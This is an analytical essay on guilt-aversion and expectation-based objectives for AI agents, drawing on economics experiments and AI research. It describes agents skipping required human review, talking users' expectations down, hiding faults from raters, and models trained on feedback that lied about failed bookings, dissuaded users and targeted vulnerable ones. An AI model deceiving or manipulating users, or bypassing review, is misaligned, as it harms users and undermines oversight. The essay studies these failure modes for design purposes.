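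Her expectation at 9 a.m. also depends on her past experience. If earlier agents have led her to expect only a patch, this agent has no reason to do better unless the formula also sets what she is entitled to as a minimum.

### Estimating what someone expects

Maya's request doesn't mention double charges, so the agent has to work out that she expects them to stop. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models anticipate such unstated requirements. It selected 12,000 conversations from 4.8 million real ones with ChatGPT, choosing those in which the user's later messages showed what the first answer had lacked. These yielded 34,876 expectations, about 2.9 per conversation.

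They then gave six models only the opening requests. When each model could list ten guesses about what the user expected, the best model covered about 40% of the real expectations. The models' answers were also scored on how well they satisfied those expectations, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). GPT-4o averaged 2.72, and the others averaged between 2.00 and 2.69.

These were old or small models, and current ones would probably do better. The benchmark is also harder than ordinary use, because it draws on follow-up messages, and users seldom send one about an expectation that ChatGPT has already met. Some follow-ups may express wishes that users formed only after reading the answer. Still, the models did worst on practical usefulness, adaptability and compliance with users' constraints, where a coding agent most needs to guess correctly.

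Li and colleagues also trained a small add-on module to pass information about likely expectations to an otherwise unchanged model. The module raised the average score from 2.17 to 2.37 for one model and from 2.39 to 2.50 for another.

A model that learns about expectations from human writing may also make a systematic error. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that people expect different responses to the same question from an AI system than from another person, but models' assumptions about their users match only what people expect from each other. The paper links this gap to sycophancy, in which models flatter users or agree with them too readily. For example, someone may hope for encouragement when asking a friend about a plan but want a frank assessment when asking an AI system.

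The agent could ask Maya what she expects. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to expect the patch or the repair, and θ is 0.8. The patch is then worth 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.6 on average, and the repair is worth 5. If a question reduces the payoff by 0.2, asking is worth 6.3 on average, because the agent can then choose whichever she expects. The formula gives the agent a reason to ask when it is unsure, but also a reason to phrase the question so that she settles for the patch.

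Researchers are already building agents that could change people's expectations instead of meeting them. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent estimates what a person believes about it and chooses actions that improve those beliefs. The aim is to make cooperation easier, but meeting an expectation and changing it require the same kind of estimate.

### How much weight to give the let-down

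In Maya's case a θ below 0.5 has no effect, and a very high θ is dangerous. Suppose her company requires a human to review every change, the reviewer is away until morning, and the designer has set a penalty of 20 for skipping the review. If the agent waits, Maya has nothing by 6 p.m. and is let down by 10, whichever fix the agent has prepared. It therefore prepares the patch, which scores 8 to the repair's 5 before any deductions, for a total of 8 − 10θ. If it installs the repair without review, Maya isn't let down and the total is 5 − 20 = −15. That is the higher total once θ is above 2.3, so the agent skips the review.

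For this task θ must therefore lie between 0.5 and 2.3, and another task would have different limits. Doubling the scale for task value also halves the weight of Maya's expectations. A larger penalty for skipping the review only raises the upper limit, but if the agent has no permission to install unreviewed changes, it cannot install them whatever the value of θ.

The formula affects choices before the agent makes them, but it does not specify how an assistant should respond after letting someone down. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, its description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. It also does not want the model's sense of security to depend on approval. This is compatible with a moderate θ, because the economists' models rely on anticipated guilt, not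 guilt felt afterwards. But Anthropic asks for an attitude and does not propose a penalty for disappointing users, and a very high θ would come close to the perfectionism it warns against.

### Reasons for and against the template

The best argument for using expectations is that they include requirements nobody thought to write down. In a standard robotics example, a robot has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan if the robot has trouble moving around. Everyone expects the robot not to do this, even though no one would think to forbid it in advance.

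Meeting expectations also lets people plan. If Maya has told a client that the page will work by tomorrow, a repair that arrives two days late may be worth much less to her than one she never counted on. An agent that considers only the quality of the repair would overlook this loss.

But people's expectations can rest on mistakes. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, includes one in which a user sees an error about a missing software module and asks for help based on a wrong assumption about its cause. The program is running in the wrong environment, so carrying out the request would not remove the error. The agent has to notice this and switch environments. It will do so if it measures let-down by the user's goal, but will carry out the useless request if it goes by the steps the user expected.

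Expectations also conflict. If Omar is counting on nobody touching the payment system while he closes the month's accounts, every option lets down either him or Maya. The formula selects the option with the smaller weighted sum, but whether this is fair depends on the weights, which the designer has to justify on other grounds. The formula also favours whoever expects more, so if two users have equal claims on the agent's last free hour, the more demanding one may get it.

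Counting only shortfalls causes two further problems. The agent avoids worthwhile risks, as Ann did when she chose the sure $5 for Bob, and the let-down term gives it no reason to exceed a low expectation. A designer can reduce both problems by including more of what matters in the task value, but the let-down term adds less as that measure improves.

### User ratings and perceived let-down

Many developers already train models on something that resembles let-down. They collect users' ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model to get higher ratings. A user can compare an answer only with what she expected and can mark down only the faults she notices. Training on ratings is therefore closer to guilt from blame than to simple guilt, because in guilt from blame the agent's guilt depends on what the other person believes at the end.

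Suppose Maya has probability q of discovering the double charges before she rates the agent's work. The patch is then worth 8 − 6θq on average, and the agent repairs the page only if θq is above 0.5. If q is 0.2, θ must exceed 2.5, five times the earlier threshold. An agent can raise its rating by making faults harder to find as well as by removing them.

The parallel isn't exact, because blame depends on the let-down that the agent seems to have intended, while a user may give a low rating without thinking about intentions. Ratings can also rise when an answer exceeds expectations, but the agent gains nothing from exceeding them in either version of guilt.

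Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much ratings depend on expectations. Each of 162 people worked with one of six language models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one.

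The description affected people's opinions of the model but had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model's real capability. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, people who had read an inflated description initially rated the model 5.46, and those who had read a deflated one rated it 4.79. The first group's opinions fell with use and the second group's rose, but the gap did not fully close. Opinions improved most among people who felt the model had met or exceeded their expectations (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales). Task performance did not significantly predict the change in opinion.

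The result for performance is weaker than it looks. A language model graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with human judges' grades, so the noise would hide a moderate relationship. People also reported both whether the model had met their expectations and what they thought of it, so a good mood could have raised both answers.

A pure let-down model predicts that overselling lowers the final rating, because the same work falls further short of what users expected. In this study, the oversold users still gave the higher final ratings. First impressions seem to move ratings towards what people were told, while disappointment lowers them.

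Expectations may also matter less in everyday use. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, satisfaction with the whole session correlated only weakly (−0.14) with the share of exchanges that fell short of expectations.

Ratings can also discourage honesty. If the agent cannot find Maya's bug, it can admit this or deliver something that looks like a fix. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were more satisfied with a refusal when the system explained it, but those who met a few explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who met none. Training on such ratings therefore gives a model a small incentive to bluff.

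Two training experiments support the general point that a model trained on users' reactions can please users without serving them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to earn more heart reactions. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the share of the model's messages with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a small model that became substantially less honest after training on feedback, nearly 40% of which was biased. Neither experiment measured let-down, so they don't support the closer parallel with blame.

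### Planning methods that already use human expectations

The robot that might break the light bulbs comes from Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, an early work on what Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University calls explicable planning. Their robot chooses the plan that minimizes

cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the human expects.

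This has the same form as the guilt formula, with α in place of θ. Suppose Maya expects the agent to edit the code and test it, which costs 5. Altering the customer database directly would cost 2 but differs from the plan she expects by 4 units. The agent does what she expects if α is above 0.75.

The robot doesn't know the expected plan, so Zhang and colleagues had people watch plans and label each action with the task it seemed to serve. A learning program then predicted labels for new plans. In their tests, a plan's score was the share of its actions that a person could label with a task. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) allows for several expected plans and measures how far the robot's plan is from the nearest one.

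Unlike let-down, this distance grows with any surprise, including a welcome one, and it doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses. The robot is predictable, but it will follow a bad plan if the person expects one.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) discusses a robot whose arm sticks out, so it might hit a wall if it takes the obvious straight route. A detour is safer but puzzles an onlooker who has not noticed the arm. The robot can take the detour and explain why, which changes the onlooker's expectation instead of the robot's plan. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) continues this work by balancing the best behaviour for the task against explanations and behaviour that people can interpret.

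Chakraborti and colleagues also ask how expectations differ from preferences. Someone may not want a robot to vacuum while they sleep, or may just not expect anyone to have designed it to do so. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest the distinction might ultimately make no difference to the algorithm. It does matter for Maya, who expects a patch after several poor fixes but still wants a repair.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a person's expectations as requirements that an agent reach some situations and avoid others. The person writes a reward function, a numerical score for the agent to maximize, that they believe will produce this behaviour. The reward is misspecified if an agent that maximizes it in the real world could violate any of the requirements.

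In the central example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one. The person wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. Any reward function that seems right to this person makes the agent press the unsafe switch, so no single reward function is correct both under the person's beliefs and in reality. The requirement to end up in the safe state applies in both cases.

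Their algorithm works backwards from the reward to the requirements:

1. It finds every situation that the agent would never enter if the person's picture were right and the agent maximized the reward. The person may want to avoid any of these.
2. It finds every situation that the agent would always reach in that case. The person may want any of these.
3. It looks for a real plan that avoids everything on the first list and reaches everything on the second.
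4. If there is no such plan, it asks the person about the situations that stand in the way, updates the lists and tries again.

In simulated grid worlds, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, even on grids of more than 100 squares. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which tries to infer the true reward from the stated one, asked no questions and violated about one to six expectations on average. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its simulated users always answered correctly and the program already knew their mistaken beliefs about the world. A real agent would have to estimate both the accuracy of users' answers and what they believe.

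Mechergui and Sreedharan use "expectation" to mean something that the person wants and believes the reward will bring about. This is closer to a preference than to a prediction, so a person who has learned to predict poor work can still require good work. Their method also has no θ. Their agent either satisfies every requirement or recognizes that it cannot, whereas a guilt-averse agent may let the person down somewhat if the task value is high enough.

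Objectives built on inferred preferences go further in this direction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proposed in 2016, the agent's only goal is to maximize the human's reward, which it has to estimate. The table shows how each objective would apply if Maya wanted a repair but predicted a patch.

| Objective | What the agent tries to reduce | What it does for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guilt | Shortfall from the result she predicts | Writes the patch |
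| Explicable planning | Difference from the plan she predicts | Writes the patch |
| Expectation alignment | Violations of her requirements | Repairs the page, if she requires an end to double charges |
| Inferred preferences | Loss of what she wants | Repairs the page |

Preferences are therefore the better guide when people expect too little. They are less useful for identifying which results people have already planned around, unless the inferred preferences include a wish not to have those plans disrupted. For example, an agent that thinks Maya would like a redesigned checkout might start on one that afternoon, although her client is counting only on a page that works. A designer could use preferences to set the agent's goal and expectations to decide what it must not change without asking.

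### What people expect of AI systems

An assistant cannot simply adopt the human standard if people expect different things from machines than from people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people consider appropriate when a model makes decisions on someone's behalf. In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 was in a dictator game. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

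An equal split received the highest rating whether a person or a language model made the decision. But people rated 8 of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model chose them, all except the three most generous, which gave the recipient at least £8. On a scale from −1 to 1, the equal split was rated about 0.2 points lower when a model chose it, nearly the largest drop for any split. Since an equal split isn't selfish, part of the objection may be to letting a model decide at all.

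In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged behavior in an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. They rated rejecting a generous offer as more acceptable if a model had made it, but their ratings did not differ significantly for low offers. The ratings also showed no significant objection to a model rejecting offers on a person's behalf. All these ratings measure what people consider proper, not what they predict, so they are more relevant to the floor in the formula than to the expectation.

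Predictions seem to depend on the game. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students each pick a number from 0 to 100. In each group of three, the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. If all players reason perfectly and expect the same of the others, they choose zero.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said the models would reason their way to zero and four expected the models to cooperate. Both models had chosen 50. The students played against other students first, so practice may explain some of the difference, and the models date from 2023.

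*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which people expected less kindness from a model. The 2,905 participants played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the money.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
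| Trusts in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in a Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |

People did not become less cooperative when they were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, even though they expected others to delegate to it. They therefore seem to expect less from a partner they know is a machine than from one that might be. This could lead a guilt-averse assistant into the low-expectation trap, where it does less for people because they expect less.

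Perfect reliability may not solve this. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, let 1,152 people exchange messages with a partner before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Partners were either people or language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The cooperative models kept all their promises, but people cooperated with them less than with other people. Only the fair models, which gave slight priority to their own interest and occasionally broke a promise, drew as much cooperation as human partners.

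People who played the fair models also gave the highest estimates of how many other participants had cooperated, while those who played the cooperative models were divided. Some apparently saw unconditional kindness as an opportunity to exploit it. The fair and cooperative models differed in both what they wrote and what they did, so the experiment does not show that broken promises helped. A user who wants a bug fixed also has less to gain from exploiting the assistant than a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has from exploiting a partner. Exploitation is more likely when an assistant negotiates with other people for its user, because those people may learn that high demands get them more.

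## Lowering or inflating expectations to change the guilt

A guilt-averse agent can reduce a let-down by doing more for the other person or by leading her to expect less. It will talk her expectation down and then shirk if four conditions hold:

1. Its guilt falls when her expectation falls.
2. It can influence her expectation before it acts.
3. The formula measures let-down from what she expects after that influence.
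4. Lowering her expectation costs the agent less than performing would.

The last condition needs a small correction because a warning seldom reduces an expectation to zero. The agent has to compare the cost of performing with the cost of the warning plus the guilt that remains.

In the hidden-effort game, the trustee gets $10 for performing. With a θ of 0.8, shirking is worth 14 − 8τ to him, where τ is the truster's confidence that he will perform. Suppose she has already entered and τ is 0.9. He can tell her not to count on him, which costs him nothing and lowers τ to 0.4.

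| | Shirking is worth | Performing is worth | He then | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.8 | **10** | performs | $20 |
| Message, let-down measured from what she expects afterwards | **10.8** | 10 | shirks | $14 |
| Message, let-down measured from what she expected before it | 6.8 | **10** | performs | $20 |

In the middle row, the message raises the trustee's utility by only 0.8 and lowers the truster's average payoff by $10.

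A trustee with a θ of 0.8 has to send the discouraging message after the truster enters, because she stays out if she puts τ at 0.4. He does best to promise before she enters and discourage her afterwards. A less sensitive trustee can lower her expectations before she decides. With a θ of 0.5, he shirks once τ is below 0.8, so he could cut τ from 0.9 to 0.7 and she would still enter.

Whether the economists' own definition allows this depends on when the game begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use the other player's initial belief, so a message sent as a move in the game comes too late to change it, and shirking stays at 6.8. But Charness and Dufwenberg explain promises by their effect on τ, so τ has to be measured after the message. If late discouragement doesn't count towards the reference expectation (the one against which the formula measures let-down), late promises can't count either.

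The truster may suspect that the message is only a tactic, but like a promise, it is self-fulfilling. If she believes it, he shirks, which makes the message accurate. If she keeps τ at 0.9 and he knows this, he performs. She therefore does better to ignore the message, provided she knows how sensitive he is to guilt.

### Paying to avoid an expectation

Some people will pay to stop an expectation from forming. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked students to divide $10 with an anonymous recipient who did not yet know about the game. After choosing a division, each student could instead take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game.

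A selfish dictator should refuse, since he can keep all $10. A dictator who cares about the recipient should refuse too, since he can keep $9 and give away $1. Guilt aversion can explain why a dictator would accept, for example if he thinks a recipient who knew about the game would expect $5.

| θ | Keeping $10 is worth | Giving $5 is worth | Leaving with $9 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **9.5** | 5 | 9 |
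| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | **9** |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | **9** |

Any dictator with θ above 0.2 leaves, including one who would otherwise have given half. Across two studies, 20 of 61 dictators took the $9. Of the 43 who had planned to give something, 17 took it, as did 3 of the 18 who had planned to keep everything.

In another version, recipients would never learn where a gift came from, because the experimenters added it to their pay for an earlier task. Only 1 of 24 dictators took the $9 and left, compared with 9 of 21 in the standard game that Dana and colleagues ran alongside it. If people had left because they disliked the choice, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, they should have left in this version too.

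The formula does not fit everyone. Twenty-six of the 61 dictators planned to give something and then turned down the $9. Under the formula, someone who gives only to avoid guilt should take the $9 and leave unless he thinks the recipient expects $1 or less, so most of these 26 probably had another motive, such as concern for the recipient. The study also cannot distinguish between simple guilt and guilt from blame, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing and blames no one.

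Dana and colleagues compare quiet exit to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 study in which a Black caller pretended to have dialled a wrong number with his last coin and asked white Americans to ring a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

An AI assistant could avoid raising expectations in the same way. Suppose it notices that Maya, the shop owner, could claim a refund from her payment provider, but the claim would take hours of work. If the assistant never mentions the refund, she expects no refund and the let-down is zero, without the assistant having lied or sent her a discouraging message.

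### Hiding how much there is to share

A trustee can also keep expectations low by understating the gains. *Information asymmetry and deception* (Clots-Figueras, Hernán-González and Kujal, 2015) reports an experiment in which an investor could send up to 100 units to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the amount by 2, 3 or 4, and the trustee chose how much to return. Only the trustee knew the multiplier, and he could report any number to the investor.

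Suppose she sends 50 units, the multiplier is 4, and she would expect half of the resulting 200 back. If he tells her the multiplier was 2, she expects only 50, so he can return 50 and keep 150 without letting her down.

In the main version, 49 trustees sent an informative number before the investor decided. Of these, 24 told the truth, 14 understated the multiplier and 11 overstated it. Afterwards, 54% of those who had understated it said they would have returned more if the investor had known the true figure, compared with 28% of the rest (p = 0.051 in a one-sided test). This difference is consistent with trustees understating the multiplier to avoid guilt.

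They may also have wanted to be believed, since investors believed 89% of reports that the multiplier was 2 but only 25% of reports that it was 4. But investors sent less money when they thought the multiplier was lower, with an average of 34 units if they thought it was 2 and 59 if they thought it was 3.

A cleaner test comes from sessions in which trustees reported the multiplier after the investment, when a low number could no longer affect what they received. If trustees understated the multiplier mainly to avoid guilt, that motive should have been clearest in these sessions. Yet those who understated it were no more likely than the others to say they would have returned more to an informed investor (about half of each group said so). The answers were hypothetical, but given these results, Clots-Figueras and colleagues have only weak evidence that people lower expectations to avoid guilt.

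Trustees also seem more willing to betray a truster who won't find out. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox kept the payoffs the same and varied whether the truster would discover a betrayal. More trustees defected when she would not discover it, as guilt from blame predicts.

### Sharing the guilt with the person let down

Guilt can also fall while expectations stay high, if the agent thinks the other person could have protected herself. *Sharing Guilt* (Inderst, Khalmetski and Ockenfels, 2019) studies an adviser who earns more by misleading a customer. Good advice is worth 1 to her and bad advice nothing. Before she hears from him, she can pay to inform herself, which leaves her with γ, between 0 and 1. She therefore relies on him only if she thinks the probability that he will tell the truth is at least γ.

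The cheaper it is for her to inform herself, the higher γ is, and the more trust she reveals by relying on the adviser anyway. Under simple guilt, he should then lie less. Suppose lying earns him 1 extra unit and β is his estimate of her confidence. He lies if his θ is below 1/β. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 2 to 1.25, so fewer advisers lie.

In the experiment, advisers instead lied more when customers could have informed themselves cheaply, even though the advisers correctly guessed that these customers trusted them more. Inderst and colleagues explain this by shared guilt: part of the responsibility shifts to a customer who could have avoided the loss. For example, if the adviser counts only half the let-down as his own, the threshold at a β of 0.8 rises from 1.25 to 2.5. This is above the original 2, so more advisers lie despite the greater trust.

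Shared guilt might also explain why trustees often don't return more when they are shown more trust. Inderst and colleagues list five experiments with results of this kind, including one by Beck and colleagues (2013). They also cite a 2006 study from outside the laboratory, in which physicians seemed to become less helpful once they learned that a patient was looking up health information online.

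Many AI products advise users to check important answers. In the simple guilt model, this advice would not excuse an error, because the formula subtracts only the let-down the agent could not have prevented. An assistant that learned from human judgements might instead follow the human pattern and take less care with users who could have checked its work.

### Raising someone else's guilt

The person with the expectation can also exploit guilt. Suppose a user thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that an agent with the trustee's payoffs and a θ of 0.8 will do the job properly. If the agent knew this, it would shirk, because shirking would be worth 11.6 to it. The user instead tells the agent that she is certain it will perform. If the agent believes her, shirking is worth only 6, so it performs and the total payoff rises from $14 to $20. If she knows in advance that her claim will work, the claim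 is true, because she has good reason to expect performance.

The tactic does more harm when many people use it. Suppose every user claims to be certain, but only a fifth are and the rest put the chance at 0.3. An agent that knows this estimates τ at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Shirking is then worth about 10.5, so the agent shirks for everyone, including those who told the truth. Exaggeration stops working on this agent once fewer than about 29% of the claims are sincere.

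Another way to raise someone's guilt is to show how much their selfish choice would hurt. Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton argued that people do this to get their way, and that it can cause resentment. For instance, when some assistant professors submit a paper to a journal, they tell the editor that their tenure review is approaching.

A 2011 experiment with 444 University of Arizona students tested whether people use this tactic and whether it works. After a truster entered, the trustee could choose $10 for her and $4 for himself, or take $6 for himself. If he took the $6, she would get either $0 or $6, with equal odds. Most trusters learned privately which amount it would be, and could either show the trustee the true figure or keep silent. Showing a zero and hiding a six should make the trustee feel most guilty. The table also includes sessions without an entry decision.

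| What the trustee knew | Chose $10 for the truster |
|---|---|
| She would otherwise get $0 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Neither figure | 7 of 61 (11%) |
| She would otherwise get $6 | 2 of 33 (6%) |

The tactic would have worked, but trusters did not use it consistently. They showed a zero 70% of the time and a six 60% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant. Some may not have thought of it, some may have felt guilty about manipulating the trustee, and some may have hoped he would reward honesty.

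Trusters lost less money this way than it might seem. At the rates in the table, hiding a zero lowered a truster's average payoff by about $2.85, but showing a six lowered it by only about 20 cents. Most trusters therefore used guilt where it made a large difference. It is also uncertain whether guilt motivated the trustees, because someone who simply wanted to keep a stranger from ending up with nothing would have reacted the same way.

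### Honest corrections and discouragement

An agent may help someone by lowering their expectations. Suppose part of the fault in Maya's payment page lies in her bank's software, so the agent's best repair is worth 6 to her instead of the 10 she expects. The quick patch is still worth 4.

| Maya expects | Let-down from the best repair | Let-down from the patch | Let-down avoided by doing the best repair |
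|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's choice depends only on the right-hand column. If the agent explains the problem with the bank and Maya lowers her expectation from 10 to 6, its reason to do the best repair is as strong as before, and she can make other plans. If it persuades her to expect even less, that reason weakens, and at 4 it disappears. The best result the agent could deliver is therefore a fairly natural boundary between correction and manipulation.

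The boundary is less clear when luck affects the result. Suppose the agent's best effort is equally likely to produce a result worth 10 or nothing, and making no effort always produces nothing. If Maya expects 10, effort reduces the average let-down from 10 to 5. If the agent honestly tells her to expect 5, the average result of its best effort, effort reduces the let-down only from 5 to 2.5. The honest forecast halves the agent's incentive to make an effort, so its designer would have to make up the difference elsewhere in the objective.

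Maya also can't easily tell which side of the boundary a warning falls on. The agent usually knows more than she does about what it could achieve, and it gains if she underestimates it.

### Rewards that an AI system can influence

An agent can change the standard by which someone judges it by lowering that person's expectations. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, but in their model an action can also change the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions), and the new state determines how the person scores later actions. A penalty for letting someone down fits this model because an expectation is a belief.

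One of their examples is a system that can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he scores this at −100, but once it has made him a believer he scores it at +100. If the system maximizes the scores he gives at the time, it loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each later one. Its total is positive from the third round on, so it converts him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might use instead. The table lists six, with the closest equivalent for a let-down penalty in the middle column.

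| Whose judgement counts | Reference expectation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Her current one | Rewards influence |
| The person's at the end | The one she holds on delivery | Gives the system a free hand to influence her |
| The person's at the start | The one she held before any contact | Can hold her to views she has outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The one she would have formed on her own | Gives up on improving her judgement |
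| One standard that the designer considers correct | What she is entitled to | Someone has to choose the standard |
| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Her current one, which the agent must leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that all eight either encourage some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Making the system plan less far ahead can prevent influence that takes several rounds to benefit it, as in the conspiracy example, but not influence that benefits it immediately, such as clickbait or a discouraging message to a truster who has already entered.

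Experiments with language models show a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

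The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but because the booking agent could not make the bookings users asked for, it learned to talk them out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who has given up the trip can't be disappointed by a failed booking. This only loosely parallels guilt aversion, because the training included no penalty for letting users down and the agent changed what users wanted as well as what they expected.

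In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated nearly everyone else properly. A guilt-averse agent would have a similar reason to lower expectations only in users who believe what it tells them, which would be hard to detect in average results.

The users were simulated, and the models are small by current standards, although Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They expect stronger training methods to make such manipulation more effective rather than less common.

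### How far the remedies go

Measuring let-down from an earlier expectation keeps the value of shirking at 6.8 in the trust game, but it protects the truster only once. If she deals with the same trustee again tomorrow, his message today lowers the expectation she starts with then. He can perform today, persuade her that it was an exception, and shirk tomorrow, when τ starts at 0.4. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for systems whose designers periodically ask people again what they want, since people may repeat preferences that the system has already influenced.

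If the reference is set early, later promises also add no guilt. If a trustee's promise raises τ from 0.4 to 0.9 but the formula still uses 0.4, breaking the promise is worth 10.8 to him. A designer could let the reference rise but never fall. The agent would then have a reason to promise as little as possible, and users could keep the reference high by exaggerating their expectations once.

It might be better to measure the truster's expectation when she enters, because that is when she relies on it. Promises made before entry would then count, and discouragement after it would not. But users of an AI assistant often make no such clear commitment, and the recipient in a quiet exit never has an expectation to measure.

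A floor based on what people are entitled to does protect that recipient, and it would give the assistant a reason to tell Maya about her refund if she has a right to it. In the hidden-effort game, a floor of $9 keeps the value of shirking at or below 6.8 whatever the trustee says. But with a θ of 0.8 and a floor below $5, the trustee can still talk the truster into expecting less and then shirk. Even a well-chosen floor gives the agent no reason to avoid changing expectations that are above it.

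A rule requiring accurate statements would prohibit a trustee from reporting a multiplier of 2 when it is 4, but it would allow him to tell the truster not to count on him and then shirk, because shirking makes the statement true. To prohibit this as well, the rule would have to compare his forecast with what he could do rather than what he will do.

Another gap is that an agent can steer users with selective truths. The weather in New York may really be bad, for example. The models that Williams and colleagues used as judges often failed to recognise this kind of steering as a problem, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal it either. In the experiment with users who rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained model's reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

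Removing the reward for influence takes away the agent's reason to lower expectations deliberately, but the agent may still lower them as a side effect. Forbidding all influence is too strict, because even reporting a delay or answering a question about a deadline changes what the user expects. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, an agent can satisfy such a ban only by doing nothing.

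They propose a more permissive rule. The system may influence a person if she would prefer the result to having no system, both by her original standards and by any others she could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be made better by some of these standards without becoming worse by others. If Maya's standards differ only in how much she expects, this rule favours the repair over the patch. She prefers the repair if she expects 10, and if the agent has lowered her expectation to 4, neither option disappoints her.

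The rule gets this result by leaving out the agent's task value, so it can't determine how much effort the repair is worth. When a person's possible standards conflict more sharply, as in the conspiracy example, the rule again permits only inaction.

A designer could also give Maya forecasts of the agent's work from a separate system that gains nothing from low expectations. That system would need evidence of what the agent can achieve, and the obvious evidence is the agent's past work. An agent that shirks today would then still lower tomorrow's forecast.

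## How to test whether an AI system responds to expectations

An experimenter can test an AI system for guilt aversion much as they would test a person, by keeping the payoffs and instructions fixed, changing what the other party expects, and seeing whether the system's choices change. Searches of arXiv and the web up to early December 2026 found no study that does this with a language model. Researchers have put models in trust games, counted the promises they break, and measured how well they reason about other players' beliefs, but they varied something other than the partner's expectation.

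### What existing experiments vary

Some trust-game studies give the model the truster's role. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), the prompt gives the model the probability that its partner will cooperate. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), the model has $10 and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount. The study reports that trust collapsed in what were then the newer GPT models. Because the model is the truster in both experiments, neither can detect guilt aversion in a trustee.

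Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied what 20 models believe about trustees. Each model read how much five trustees had returned and predicted what share another would return. A program turned the prediction into five new examples, showed them to the model afresh, and repeated this 30 times. By then the starting examples no longer mattered, so the remaining predictions reflect the model's default belief. People return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human pattern, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower. These beliefs about what trustees usually do don't show whether a model would return more to a truster who expected more.

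Studies of broken promises change what partners can expect, but they change the promise at the same time. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each of nine models a public announcement in six games and then let it choose in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. This rate therefore cannot distinguish keeping one's word from avoiding guilt. The prompts also told the models to maximize their own payout, and the models had not written the announcements.

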